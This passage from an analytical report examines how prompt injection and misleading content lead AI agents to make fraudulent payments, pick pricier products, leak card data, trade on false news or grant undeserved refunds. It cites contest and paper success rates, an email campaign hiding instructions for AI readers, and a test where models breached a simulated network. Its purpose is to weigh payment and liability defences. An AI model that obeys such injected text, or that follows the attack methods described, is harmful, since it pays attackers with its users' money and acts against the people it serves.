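In eight sessions, contestants pasted in text that imitated the output of the bank's tool for verifying recipients, as if the tool had already approved the payee. When Uchibeke replayed the full conversations, these attempts caused 111 of the 140 failures, across seven models. The forged approval did not affect the check, which compares the actual recipient with the list.

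Few attacks worked on more than a model or two. Of 2,809 attacks replayed as full conversations at these levels, 73 beat at least one model and none beat more than five of the 14. This is bad for a bulk attacker, who can't choose which model visits a page. Five models never paid a forbidden recipient, but their users may still need a check, because the contestants wrote their attacks for the contest's own agent and could not revise them for each of the 14 models, as an adaptive attacker would.

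Uchibeke founded the company that develops this check and so has an interest in the result. But the score is a count of executed transfers, which leaves little room for judgement, and Uchibeke published the data. The bank held no real money, and its agent had only one way to pay. Contestants typed their attacks straight into the chat, so the failure rate for the models alone may not predict well how often injections on web pages would succeed. Every request in the test came from an attack, so the test didn't measure how often the check would refuse an ordinary purchase.

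A fixed check cannot detect a dishonest payee who is already on the approved list. At one level, the agent could pay only one approved address, and 809 of 1,293 attacks got all 14 models to pay it. The policy allowed these payments, and Uchibeke did not judge whether they were justified. If the attacker had owned that address, the check would still have allowed all of these payments.

A payee list protects a user less the more freely the agent may shop. A company that pays the same twenty suppliers every month can keep its list short and check each entry, but a shopper who wants the cheapest desk lamp on the internet can't name the shop in advance. At the contest's most permissive level, where the agent could pay anyone up to $50,000, the check allowed 1,912 of 1,928 transfers.

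### What a signed purchase proves

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), first released in 2025, is meant for agents that buy from sellers the user has not approved beforehand. It records the user's consent in mandates, which are documents with a digital signature that reveals any later change. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe version 0.2, which Google released in April 2026. With the user present, a purchase goes as follows:

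1. The user asks a shopping agent for a product, and the agent fills a cart with the merchant.
2. The merchant signs the final checkout.
3. The agent asks a credential provider, which acts as the user's wallet, for the available payment methods and chooses one.
4. The agent drafts a checkout mandate for the merchant and a payment mandate for the payment companies. Both contain the same digital fingerprint of the merchant's checkout, so neither works with a different cart.
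5. A "trusted surface", such as a screen in the user's wallet, shows the user what the mandates contain. Once the user approves, the system signs them.
6. The credential provider verifies the payment mandate and issues a payment token for this purchase.
7. The agent passes the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with the checkout it signed. The merchant's payment processor then settles the payment, and the agent receives receipts.

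If the user will be absent, the first signature comes earlier, when the user approves open mandates. These mandates set limits, such as a desk lamp for under $40, and name the agent's cryptographic key. The agent later fills a cart and signs the final mandates with that key. The merchant and the credential provider must then check that the purchase stays within the user's limits.

Aviv and colleagues assume that no language model runs the trusted surface. Human approval protects the user only if the agent cannot reach the approval channel.

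The signatures show which cart the user or agent approved and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the agent chose the product freely. In a small first test of this, Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026, *Whispers of Wealth*) built an AP2 shopping agent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it ten times for outdoor basketball shoes. All the mandates were valid, but with an instruction hidden in one product's description, the agent ranked that product first every time, and in six trials this clearly contradicted the request. Without the instruction, it never favoured an irrelevant product.

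*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) tests three attacks on the Gemini Flash-Lite models that AP2's sample agents use by default. In all three, a malicious merchant writes the product text.

| Attack | Success rate | Does their proposed defence block it? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent fetches another user's payment methods | 90% | Yes |
| The agent builds a cart that differs from what the user saw | 56% | Yes |
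| A factual claim makes the agent choose a dearer product | 73.3% | No, but it asks the user about unapproved spending |

The third attack contains no instruction. The merchant adds a sentence about stock or about which product replaced which, and the agent infers that it should choose the more expensive item instead of the cheaper one. Training a model to ignore injected commands would not obviously help. The attack worked on all 17 Google models that Louck and colleagues tried, but it worked on a model from another company only 1.2% of the time, which suggests that some kind of training can help.

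Their defence ties each line of the cart to the listing the agent saw, and each request for payment methods to the user's own session. In their tests, it blocked the first two attacks and rejected no legitimate purchases. In the third attack, the cart matches the listing, so the defence can only ask the user to confirm spending that the original request did not authorise. A stated budget would avoid these confirmations, but it would also let a merchant steer the agent towards anything within the budget.

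AP2's own security document, quoted by Louck and colleagues, calls preventing prompt injection "infeasible" and relies on limits in the mandates to contain the damage. But developers have to set those limits. Version 0.2 comes with two sample shopping agents. The one for absent users sets a price range and a list of allowed payees. The one for users who are present sets no limits, and the software treats an empty list as imposing no restrictions. A developer who starts from that sample therefore depends on the user noticing a bad cart.

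The limits also come too late for the first attack, because the agent looks up payment methods before any mandate exists. Aviv and colleagues catalogued 48 threats to AP2 and rated eight high-risk. They built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment to study, so it is unknown how often these attacks would work against real customers.

### Cards and stablecoins

*Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard have released products to manage the risk from agents, and are working with the payment company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. Knowing which agent is paying could help a shop turn away impostors. But a hijacked agent would still pass the check, because it follows the attacker's instructions under its real identity.

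Mastercard's Verifiable Intent keeps proof of what the user authorised. According to Louck and colleagues, this proof helps settle a dispute afterwards but does not prevent the payment. Even so, card payments have an advantage for the user of a hijacked agent because they allow chargebacks and holdbacks.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, developed x402 for payments between programs. The name comes from 402, the code a web server sends for "payment required". When an agent requests something that costs money, the server replies with this code, a price and a payment address. The agent signs a transfer, usually in a stablecoin, and repeats the request with the signed payment attached. The seller doesn't need a merchant account, which is convenient when programs buy data for a cent at a time. But this also removes the acquiring bank, where intervention hurt spammers most.

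A stablecoin transfer also has no chargeback, and the token's issuer may freeze the funds too late. So q could be close to 1 for the licence seller, who would break even at 429 page loads instead of 577 with everything else unchanged.

The comparison is more even for the payer. An agent whose wallet holds $20 can't lose more than $20, and each signature authorises only one transfer. A card number entered on a dishonest shop's form can be reused elsewhere, up to the card's limit, unless the issuer blocks it. A small wallet therefore protects fairly well against a $5,000 request but hardly at all against a $3 one, while the right to dispute a charge helps most when the sum is large enough for the user to notice.

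### Where the $3 licence scam stops

Each control deals with the fake licence page differently.

| Control | What happens to the payment |
|---|---|
| $50 spending cap | It goes through, because $3 is far below the cap |
| List of approved payees | It stops before any money moves, unless the seller is on the list |
| AP2 with the user present | It stops if the user reads the screen and refuses |
| AP2 with the user absent and only a price limit | It goes through |
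| AP2 with the user absent and a list of allowed payees | It stops when the credential provider checks the payment mandate |
| Card payment with a right to dispute | It goes through, and the user gets the $3 back only after noticing and complaining |
| Card payment with a week's hold on the seller's takings | It goes through, but the attacker gets nothing if the payment company finds the fraud within the week |
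| x402 | It goes through, and the attacker can move the money at once |

The payee list does best, but it would let the payment through if it approved Stripe as a whole rather than particular merchants. The seller takes card payments through Stripe, as thousands of honest businesses do.

AP2 has a similar pitfall. In the purchase that Aviv and colleagues describe, the merchant checks the checkout mandate, but in this attack the merchant is the attacker. A user might limit the agent to desk lamps, but if only the merchant verifies this limit, the licence seller can ignore it. The credential provider works for the user and checks the payment mandate, so the limits on price and payee need to be in the payment mandate.

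When the user is present, the attack's profitability depends on how many people refuse. A screen showing "developer licence, $3" describes the purchase accurately but omits that the software is fake. If half the users approved, p would be 0.075 and the seller would break even at 1,875 loads. The attack would lose money only if more than 72% refused, and someone who has just asked an agent to get a package working has a reason to approve.

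All of this holds only if the agent has no other way to pay. The attacker's page offers a Stripe link and an Ethereum address, neither of which is an AP2 checkout. An agent that can pay only through AP2 could not buy the licence unless the attacker signed up as an AP2 merchant. An agent that also holds the user's card number could type it into the form and pay without using the mandates.

### Who pays when an agent is tricked

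*AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, gives the example of a very small business whose agent settles routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays it without the owner clicking on anything or approving the payment.

British law offers two ways to get the money back, but neither fits this case well. Banks must promptly refund payments that the customer did not authorise, but a customer can give consent in advance. The business knowingly let the agent pay invoices, so the bank can argue that the business authorised this payment. The owner can reply that the consent covered paying suppliers at known bank details, not paying whoever edits an invoice. The rules do not settle how far such consent extends.

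The other way is the October 2024 reimbursement rule for victims of authorised fraud. It covers businesses this small, but only when the fraudster deceives or manipulates a consumer. In RUSI's example, the fraudster manipulated only software. If neither applies, the business bears the whole loss, and the bank that held the fraudster's account pays nothing.

American banks are using their terms of service to move the loss to customers. Under Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, which took effect on November 24, 2026, requests made through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you." Collins (2026), in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*, reports that big banks are telling customers they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or is hacked.

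It is uncertain whether such terms will hold. American law limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers, but the limit generally does not apply if the customer gave account access to the person who made the transfer. The newsletter article *Banks are locking out AI Agents and shifting the losses to customers* (Beliūnas, 2026) argues that sharing a password with an agent therefore shifts the liability to the customer. A customer could answer that they gave access to the agent, not to the stranger who hijacked it. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test consumer protection law and lead to litigation. PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reports that regulators are also taking an interest in the banks' policies.

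Some banks have gone further and shut agents out. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan Chase limited or blocked outside agents in October. Bank of America said its restriction would last while it worked out who is liable for payments that an AI authorises. A blocked agent can't make a fraudulent transfer, so these restrictions do protect customers. The banks also have a commercial motive unrelated to hijacking, because an agent could move idle money to an account that pays more interest. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest, and paying 3% on them would cost $47 billion a year.

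Other banks want to allow agents under clearer rules. *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026), a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, reports that NatWest, Bank of America, ING, ASB, Capital One and Commonwealth Bank of Australia published joint principles in September. The banks warned that agents may type customers' card details straight into websites or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection. They also wrote that consumers don't know whether they will be protected or whom to ask for help. One of their proposals would require disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction. Banks could then treat these payments differently, for example by delaying an agent's first payment to a new account.

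If customers bear the loss, they have a reason to set low caps and short payee lists, but they have little means of choosing a safer model. Louck and colleagues found resistant and vulnerable models from the same companies at the same prices, so customers can't judge a model's resistance by its maker or price. Customers also can't see hundreds of $3 payments collecting in the recipient's account. Banks and payment companies can, but they gain little from looking if their terms leave every loss with the customer. British firms seem to have looked harder once they had to share the cost of refunds.

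If banks had to cover every loss, customers could send money to a friend and blame the agent, and the bank would struggle to disprove it. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Banks would then have a good reason to ban agents altogether. AI companies pay nothing under either British refund route, though they could do more than banks or customers to prevent these attacks because they train the models, choose the default limits and can see the same attack reach many users.

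Signed limits could make liability easier to divide. If a user signs a mandate that allows payments to three shops and the agent pays a fourth, the record shows that someone failed to enforce the limit, and the credential provider or bank responsible could reasonably bear the loss. That would give providers and banks a reason to enforce limits properly, and users would still have a reason to set sensible ones. The receiving bank could share the cost, as it does under the British rule, so that it keeps looking for accounts that collect stolen money.

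This division works badly when the manipulated purchase stays within the limits. If a false claim about stock leads a shopper's agent to choose a more expensive lamp, the purchase of that lamp still carries a valid signature. In a dispute, the merchant could produce the mandate as proof that the customer wanted it.

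## Routes to profit that need no payment from the victim

An agent with no card, bank account or wallet can still make money for an attacker, for example by giving away a password or recommending the attacker's product. Spending caps and payee lists don't prevent this. To cut off the income, defenders have to find out who pays the attacker.

### What a stolen card is worth

In *Checkout Checkup*, Rouge, Yeung and colleagues at the US Federal Trade Commission followed stolen card details from theft to first use. In 2018 they found 50 online shops that appeared to contain skimming code, which copies what customers type at the checkout and sends it to a thief. They tried to buy something from each shop with a different card, then watched the cards until March 2019.

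Thieves tried to use 15 of the 50 cards. They made 45 attempts worth $1,342.91, or about $27 for each of the 50 cards exposed. One card accounted for $800 of this, in eight attempts to spend $100 each at the game store Steam. Among the 15 cards, the median time from theft to first misuse was 91 days.

At most about $245 of these attempts could have succeeded, because 18 of the cards were empty and the rest held only $20 each. Thieves would have taken more from ordinary cards, and the researchers could not see most attempts that exceeded a card's balance. The study is therefore a poor guide to a thief's income, but it shows that a theft may produce no visible fraud for months.

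In 2017 the same researchers posted 33 cards on a public website, and thieves tried to use 30 of them within eight days. Anyone could see those cards, so each thief had to act before the others. A hijacked agent, like skimming code, would send card details to a single thief, who could use them later or sell them. Any delay gives banks time to replace the cards if someone discovers the theft. An AI company that finds an injection could check which agents loaded the page and warn their users.

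In *Swiped*, Aliapoulios, Ballard and colleagues analysed leaked records from a shop that sold stolen cards from 2015 to 2019. About 60% of its 19 million cards never sold, but most of these were copies of magnetic stripes, which criminals use to make counterfeit cards. The shop had few card details for online purchases, the kind an agent could leak, and sold 84% of them at a median price of $12.61.

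After refunds and the shop's commission, whoever supplied the online details received roughly $7.60 for each card listed, compared with the $2.40 that the seller of the fake $3 licence keeps from each payment. If an injection obtained card details as often as the licence page is assumed to obtain payments, the attacker would break even at about 144 page loads instead of 577. The injection would probably succeed less often, because a request for a full card number is more suspicious than a $3 charge, and some agents pay with a token and never see the number.

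### Closing the shops or spoiling the goods

Police have closed several markets for stolen data. In April 2023 the FBI seized the web domains of Genesis Market, which sold stolen logins in packages that a buyer could load into a browser. According to The Record's *Suspicion stalks Genesis Market’s competitors following FBI takedown* (2023), police arrested almost 120 users within a day, and the FBI obtained information on about 59,000 accounts. A rival, Russian Market, stopped listing new goods for a week. By mid-May it had about 15% more listings than before the seizure, although an analyst warned that the extra goods would not necessarily have gone to Genesis. Russian Market sold raw data, which is harder for inexperienced criminals to use, so the number of listings may understate the harm to buyers.

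In *SoK*, Marjanov and Hutchings reviewed 15 years of research and found that markets have become shorter-lived. Some sellers now work on several platforms at once so they can keep selling if one closes. A market for stolen data is therefore easier to replace than an acquiring bank.

Defenders can also make the stolen data less useful. While the card shop was operating, American banks were adding chips to their cards. Criminals can't easily copy a chip, but they can copy the magnetic stripe on the same card and use it at any store that still accepts a swipe. From October 2015, stores became liable for counterfeit fraud on chip cards they swiped. After that, the card shop sold 84% of its data from cards without chips but only 35% of its data from chip cards.

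Yet the card shop's revenue still rose to $33.5 million in 2018, because suppliers brought in so much chip-card data that selling even 35% of it earned a lot. Aliapoulios and colleagues also cite a Federal Reserve estimate that in-person card fraud fell by $770 million after chips arrived, while fraud without the physical card rose by $1.2 billion. We would expect this pattern if criminals had moved to online purchases, though other causes may have contributed to the rise.

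### Login tokens that work on only one device

After a user logs in, a website gives the browser a session cookie, a small file that proves on later visits that the user has logged in. A thief who copies the cookie can often enter the account without a password.

Campobasso and Allodi (2023), in *Know Your Cybercriminal*, watched a Russian market for stolen passwords and cookies for 161 days. They estimated that it sold up to about 700 browser profiles a day for up to $4,000 in total, or less than $6 each. A profile's chance of selling fell sharply after the first day and was negligible after the sixth, perhaps because buyers took the best profiles first. If cookies expired within an hour, few would still work by the time someone bought them.

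Short cookie lifetimes alone would force users to log in constantly. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) describes how Google avoids this. Chrome creates a pair of cryptographic keys in the computer's security chip, and the private key cannot leave the chip. The website issues short-lived cookies and renews them only when Chrome proves that it holds the key. A thief who copies a cookie to another computer can't renew it.

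Google turned on Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) by default for Workspace customers using Chrome on Windows in May 2026, according to its *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions but give no figure. Other websites have to add support themselves, and thieves can switch to those that haven't.

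Device-bound cookies reduce what a thief can resell, but they don't stop a hijacked agent from misusing the account. An agent in the user's own browser is already on the right device, so it can open the user's mailbox and forward the contents without stealing a cookie. Passwords and API keys may also still work on other devices.

### Limits on where data may go

The skimming study also offers some evidence on how to stop data from leaving. Rouge and colleagues recorded the web traffic at ten of the shops that led to misuse, and in every case the card details went to a domain outside the shop. Some of these domains had innocent-looking names such as g-analytics.com, and one was PayPal's, which may have been a normal payment. In seven cases the details were encoded or encrypted, so a filter searching for the card number could have missed them. A rule that card details may go only to the shop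 and its known payment company would have blocked most of these transfers, even if the details were disguised.

A program outside the model could enforce a similar rule on an agent. The rule must cover the pages the agent opens as well as the forms it submits, because an attacker can put data in a web address. The skimming code at the other three shops sent data this way, and a hijacked agent could do the same just by following a link.

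A list of permitted destinations has the same weaknesses as a list of approved payees, and an agent that is allowed to email anyone can easily bypass it.

### Selling through a manipulated recommendation

A seller can earn money without accessing the user's account by getting an agent to rank their product first. Suppose hidden text in a listing leads to 200 extra sales of a $40 lamp. A seller who makes $10 on each lamp gains $2,000. An affiliate, who earns a commission when a buyer arrives through their link, would earn $400 on the same sales at a rate of 5%.

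In the profit equation, the seller's q is close to 1, because the customers receive real lamps and the bank sees ordinary sales. If the lamp was already for sale, c and F are close to zero. Banks have little reason to intervene, so it is up to the companies that bring the seller customers to act. A search engine can demote the page, a marketplace can remove the listing, and an affiliate network can refuse the commission. AI companies can also keep their agents from reading the page.

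How much this deters a seller depends on what else the seller would lose. If the lamp seller normally makes $5,000 a month on the marketplace, a 40% chance of being caught and suspended for a month cancels out the $2,000 gain. A seller who opened an account only for this scheme has no honest income to lose, so the marketplace has to act before the sales happen or hold back the proceeds.

A competitor could have planted the hidden text to get the seller punished, which is also a risk when closing merchant accounts. Some manipulation also contains no instruction to detect. In the earlier test of Google's shopping protocol, a false claim about stock was enough to make agents choose a more expensive product. A marketplace could check such a claim against its own stock records, but a search engine usually couldn't.

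There is little evidence that these measures work against manipulated AI recommendations. Counts of promotional injections show that companies value recommendations, but not how many sales a recommendation brings or how many sales a penalty would prevent.

### False news for trading agents

Some agents trade shares in response to the news, and an attacker can mislead them without hidden instructions. *Fake News, Real Crashes* built a small trading agent on GPT-4o-mini and gave it market data and news for 15 American stocks, then added a false item to the news and recorded whether the agent changed its order.

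False information changed the decision 62% of the time, compared with 14% for conventional injected commands. Two false items of about 30 words each worked in every run on all 15 stocks. One reported the arrest of the company's chief executive. Removing either its source or its urgent wording made it fail every time, even though the claim stayed the same.

Training a model to ignore commands would not solve this, because the agent's job is to act on news. When the false item looked like an ordinary headline, four models from three companies changed their decisions in 46–72% of trials. The arrangement of agents mattered more than the model. The attack's success rate was 75% with a single agent and 74% when three specialist agents debated as equals, but 9% when the specialists reported to another agent that combined their views before a trader acted.

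The researchers tested one agent or one small team at a time, using two months of real prices for six stocks, which the agents' orders could not change. They did not simulate a crowd of agents reading the same feed. They claim that one post, costing less than a cent, could influence every agent in such a crowd, but they multiplied a single agent's trades and assumed that the others would react alike.

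The attacker's profit of about $10 per agent is also an estimate, based on how far an order might move the price of a thinly traded stock. To collect it, the attacker needs capital and an account with a broker. Brokers in regulated markets check customers' identities and record their trades, so investigators can look for accounts that bet on a fall just before a false report appeared. The search would be difficult if the attacker traded small amounts through other people's accounts, and the study did not test whether such a search would work.

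A broker also can't stop an attacker who moves share prices without trading. In 2013 the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group, took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted a false report of explosions at the White House, which caused American shares to lose an estimated $136 billion in value within three minutes.

### Refunds from a company's own agent

Here the attacker is the customer, and the victim is the company that runs the agent. The customer types the manipulation straight into the chat, so this is direct prompt injection rather than the hijacking of a web agent.

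*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested 100 attempts to obtain undeserved refunds, discounts and similar favours in ten kinds of customer service. Five models each wrote one reply per attempt, and two AI judges scored how far each reply complied. Attacks succeeded about 56% of the time against an airline's agent, 28% against a hotel's front desk, and only 2–6% in the most resistant settings. The most effective technique, which split a request into harmless-looking parts for the agent to combine, worked about 26% of the time overall.

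The agents had no tools, so a success means the agent agreed to the request, not that the company paid. The ranking of industries is also rough, because there were only about ten attempts for each kind of service.

Companies are in a strong position to stop this fraud because the money or goods must come from their own systems. A shop can send refunds only to the card used for the purchase, cap them at the purchase price and have a person approve large ones. It can also cancel a wrongly discounted order before dispatch. The vending machine that OpenAI's attacking model manipulated had less protection, since a customer could walk away with a $100 item bought for 50 cents. An airline has a similar problem if it discovers only after the flight that a free rebooking was granted by mistake.

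Customers who repeat the trick also need new accounts and purchases, and the company can check for that pattern. Zhang's benchmark did not include such checks.

### Stolen computing time

An attacker could also make an agent run programs at the user's expense, for example to mine cryptocurrency. Mining pays whoever does the computing, and no bank or shop has to approve the income. A browsing agent offers little computing power to steal, but a coding agent with access to a company's cloud account offers much more. The cloud provider can't stop the mining network from paying, but it can cap the account's spending and shut down programs the customer did not expect.

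### Which routes have a chokepoint

The acquiring bank was a useful chokepoint because many spammers depended on it and took weeks to replace it. Only some of the other routes to profit depend on anything similar.

| What the attacker sells or obtains | Is there a chokepoint? |
|---|---|
| Stolen data and credentials | No. Buyers and sellers can move to another market |
| A higher ranking | Yes, if the seller depends on one marketplace, search engine or affiliate network |
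| Trades by misled agents | Partly. Brokers can identify the attacker in regulated markets, but not always distinguish the attacker from honest traders |
| Refunds and discounts | Yes. The company controls its own payments and deliveries |
| Computing time for mining | No. The network pays without asking who owns the computer |

Of these, only the company facing refund fraud both fully controls the payout and has a direct reason to stop it. A marketplace may earn a fee on the extra lamps it sells, so it has less reason to look for manipulation. Payment companies similarly profited from fake antivirus sellers.

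Where there is no chokepoint, defenders have to act before the attacker has anything to sell. For data, this means hardening the model, keeping secrets away from the agent and limiting where the agent can send data. Device-bound cookies also help because they make stolen cookies useless to buyers in every market.

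## Targeted, high-value compromise: where the comparison with spam fails

Payment measures hurt spammers because of how their business worked, and an attacker who targets one valuable agent may have a very different business. Such an agent might pay a company's suppliers, change its software or read its chief executive's email, and hijacking it once could be worth more than months of spam.

### What helped against spam

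| Condition | Pharmacy spam | An attack on one company's payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Thin margins | At market rates, sending a million emails cost about 20 times the spammer's commission on them | One payment can cover the cost of the attack many times over |
| Many small sales | Baskets averaged just under $100 | One transfer of tens of thousands of dollars may be enough |
| Shared banks | Three banks served over 95% of the spam | Any account that accepts transfers will do, and the attacker may need it only once |
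| Money as the only aim | Sellers wanted nothing else | The attacker may want secrets or damage |
| Test purchases that reveal the account | Anyone could buy from the shop | Only the victim sees the account details |

A pharmacy advertised through spam needed its merchant account to last through thousands of orders, but a thief who needs only one transfer doesn't care about losing the account the next day. Chargeback limits don't help either, since they depend on many customers complaining.

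The shortage of money mules also matters less in targeted attacks. It may limit an attacker with 10,000 hijacked agents, but hardly one who needs a single account this month. A large sum does narrow the choice of account, because a transfer of $88,000 to a student looks odd. The thief may need a company's account or several mules.

Investigators can't place an order with an attacker who sells nothing, so they learn the account number only if a victim reports the attack or a filter catches the message that contains it. If the attacker sends similar invoices to hundreds of companies, one alert recipient can report the number, and the bank can freeze the account before others pay. If the attacker targets only one company, there may be no such warning.

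### Why most people never meet a targeted attacker

Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* starts by comparing how costs grow in bulk and targeted attacks. When a bulk attacker doubles the number of victims, the cost increases much less than twofold, so profit more than doubles. In a targeted attack the cost doubles too, because every victim takes effort.

This leaves the targeted attacker with far fewer victims for the same money. Herley takes a spam campaign of 350 million emails that brought in $2,800, and assumes that it just broke even. Someone who spent $2,800 on an hour of minimum-wage work per victim would reach 386 people, about 900,000 times fewer. To earn at least as much from the same budget, the targeted attacker needs

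N₁Y₁V₁ ≥ N₂Y₂V₂

where N is the number of people reached, Y is the share of them on whom the attack works, and V is the average amount taken from each of those. The left side describes the targeted attack and the right side the bulk attack. If the bulk attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, and the targeted attacker takes 1,000 times as much from each victim, the targeted attack must also work at least ten times as often.

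A higher success rate could in principle make up for the whole difference, because pharmacy spam led to a sale less than once in ten million emails. Herley thought this unpromising. In one experiment, ordinary phishing emails fooled 16% of people and personalised ones fooled 72%, only 4.5 times as many. Bulk attackers also drive down the price of whatever they steal, as happened with hijacked computers, while the targeted attacker still has to pay for every victim.

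The targeted attacker therefore has to look for people worth much more than average, which works only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can identify them. Wealth is concentrated in this way, since fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth, but identifying valuable targets is harder. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010), a report on Herley's talk about the paper, an attacker often has little idea whether a system holds anything easy to sell, and finding out takes time and money. Most people, however careless, escape targeted attacks because they aren't worth this effort.

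Web agents fit this description only partly. Someone who plants text on a public page can't tell which visiting agent can approve an $88,000 payment. But companies publish the names and job titles of their finance staff, and an attacker can email those people directly. Value is concentrated and visible among these employees, even if the attacker doesn't know which of them use an agent.

### Whether AI removes this protection

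Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers have had to choose between reaching many victims and tailoring the attack to each, and that language models let them do both. In one experiment, they gave a model the emails of each of 150 Enron employees and asked it to describe the people each employee wrote to. The model identified one employee who was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use. This required comparing how he wrote to his wife with how he wrote to the colleague, so no single email would have been enough. Only the strongest model they tried could do this reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, or tens of dollars per employee.

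In another case, a model operated a bank's website in a logged-in session. It made 11 clicks and filled in 7 fields to send $500 to a new recipient, at a cost of $3. The model removed the labour, but a real thief would still have failed because this bank asks for a second confirmation before a transfer to someone new.

Carlini and colleagues also ran a model on 200 browser extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. Attackers had ignored such software because so few people use it. For $270, the model found 19 real vulnerabilities, three of them severe. They judged this too expensive to be worthwhile for criminals at the time, but prices were falling fast. A model released in 2024 was already better at finding passwords than the original GPT-4, at less than a hundredth of the price.

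Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make the same argument in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They add that the agents don't have to be reliable, because if each attempt costs almost nothing, an attacker can fail at most targets and still profit. They conclude that defenders should build attacking agents in closed test networks to find out what criminals will be able to do.

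Suppose that AI cuts the cost of studying a victim from $7.25, an hour's pay at minimum wage, to 10 cents. A budget of $2,800 then reaches 28,000 people instead of 386. The spammer still reaches 12,500 times as many, so Herley's reasoning still holds for most of the public. But the targeted attacker can now profit from victims worth about a seventieth as much as before, so a small firm that no criminal would have spent a day on might become worth attacking.

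AI also makes it easier for attackers to find valuable targets. A model can read thousands of company websites, or search a stolen mailbox for the largest unpaid invoice. If the attacker has hijacked an email agent, that agent can do the search at its owner's expense.

AI makes less difference to attacks on the most valuable targets. Someone who expected to steal $10 million could already pay people for months of preparation. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought that well-funded states would gain little from the models of the time, both for this reason and because expert humans were still better at finding and exploiting flaws. The second reason has since become much weaker.

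### A company network for $168

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, describes how two OpenAI models attacked a simulated company network. The institute had reviewed the network's design for weaknesses and had not planted any way in, so the models had to find one. Both succeeded without human help in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

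The test shows what the skilled work that made attacks on a single company expensive now costs, though it did not involve hijacking an agent. A security consultant would charge more than $168 for a day's work.

A criminal would probably have to pay more. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards against hacking, which a customer can't do. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. A company with staff watching for intruders might notice an attack that takes five hours.

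Criminals could avoid the safeguards by using open models. According to The Decoder, these were about seven months behind the leading closed models on an older and weaker test network. A run of 100 million tokens on that network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the cheaper models didn't necessarily get as far. If the same lag applied to GPT-6.2 Astra, an open model might match it by mid-2027. The AI Security Institute warns that its measurements of the lag do not predict whether open models will repeat the most recent jumps.

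Because intrusion is cheap, attackers also have an alternative to injection. If a company uses a model that resists injected instructions, an attacker may break into its network instead and steal the agent's passwords. Hardening the model would then have shifted the attack to the network without reducing the theft, and the company would have to rely on limits to what someone with those passwords can do.

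### Invoices for $88,000

*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that Sublime Security, an email security company, observed on October 22, 2026. Financial controllers received emails that appeared to come from a founder or chief executive of their own company. The attached invoice, for about $88,000, impersonated a real cybersecurity firm. The attacker included made-up earlier messages to give the request a history, and a 10% discount that was about to expire to make the controller hurry.

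The attacker also put an instruction in the emails, using characters that mail programs don't display, for any AI system reading the message to forward it, with the invoice, to an address beginning "ap.confirm+" at the company's own domain. Many mail systems ignore the plus sign and whatever follows it, so such an address can lead to an ordinary mailbox. The attacker put a variation of the controller's username after the plus sign, and apparently hoped the message would reach accounts payable or another agent that handles invoices.

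The agent would only have forwarded the invoice within the company, and the invoice might then have looked like one the controller had accepted. A spending cap on the email agent would not have applied because the agent would not have paid anyone, and a rule against emailing outsiders would have allowed the message.

Neither Trent nor Sublime reports that an agent obeyed the instruction or that a company paid. When Sublime tested several models, some outputs omitted the hidden text, some included it in the summary, and some flagged the injection and recommended reporting the email. The visible part was an ordinary invoice fraud that could succeed without an agent, so the injection gave the attacker a second way to succeed at almost no extra cost.

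Attackers who seek such large sums no longer limit themselves to a few victims. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated the chief executives of the companies receiving them. Each email sought a bank transfer of nearly $50,000, and the emails showed signs that the attacker had used generative AI to write the template. At the spammers' old rate of just under $80 per million emails, the attacker could lose four-fifths of a single $50,000 payment to banks and launderers and still keep more than a hundred times what the emails cost to send.

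### How these sums compare with the cost of an attack

For an attack on one target, the profit equation gives the lowest chance of success at which the attacker breaks even:

p = cost of the attack ÷ (v × q)

Suppose the attacker asks for $88,000. A successful attack leaves the attacker $17,600 if q is 0.2, the level at which the $3 licence attack loses money at any volume, and $1,760 if banks and launderers cut q to 0.02.

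| Money spent on one target | p needed if q = 0.2 | p needed if q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| $120, for a full search against the model hardened with SecPO | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| $168, for a network like the one in the test | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| $1,300, for a working injection against that hardened model, including failed searches | 7.4% | 74% |

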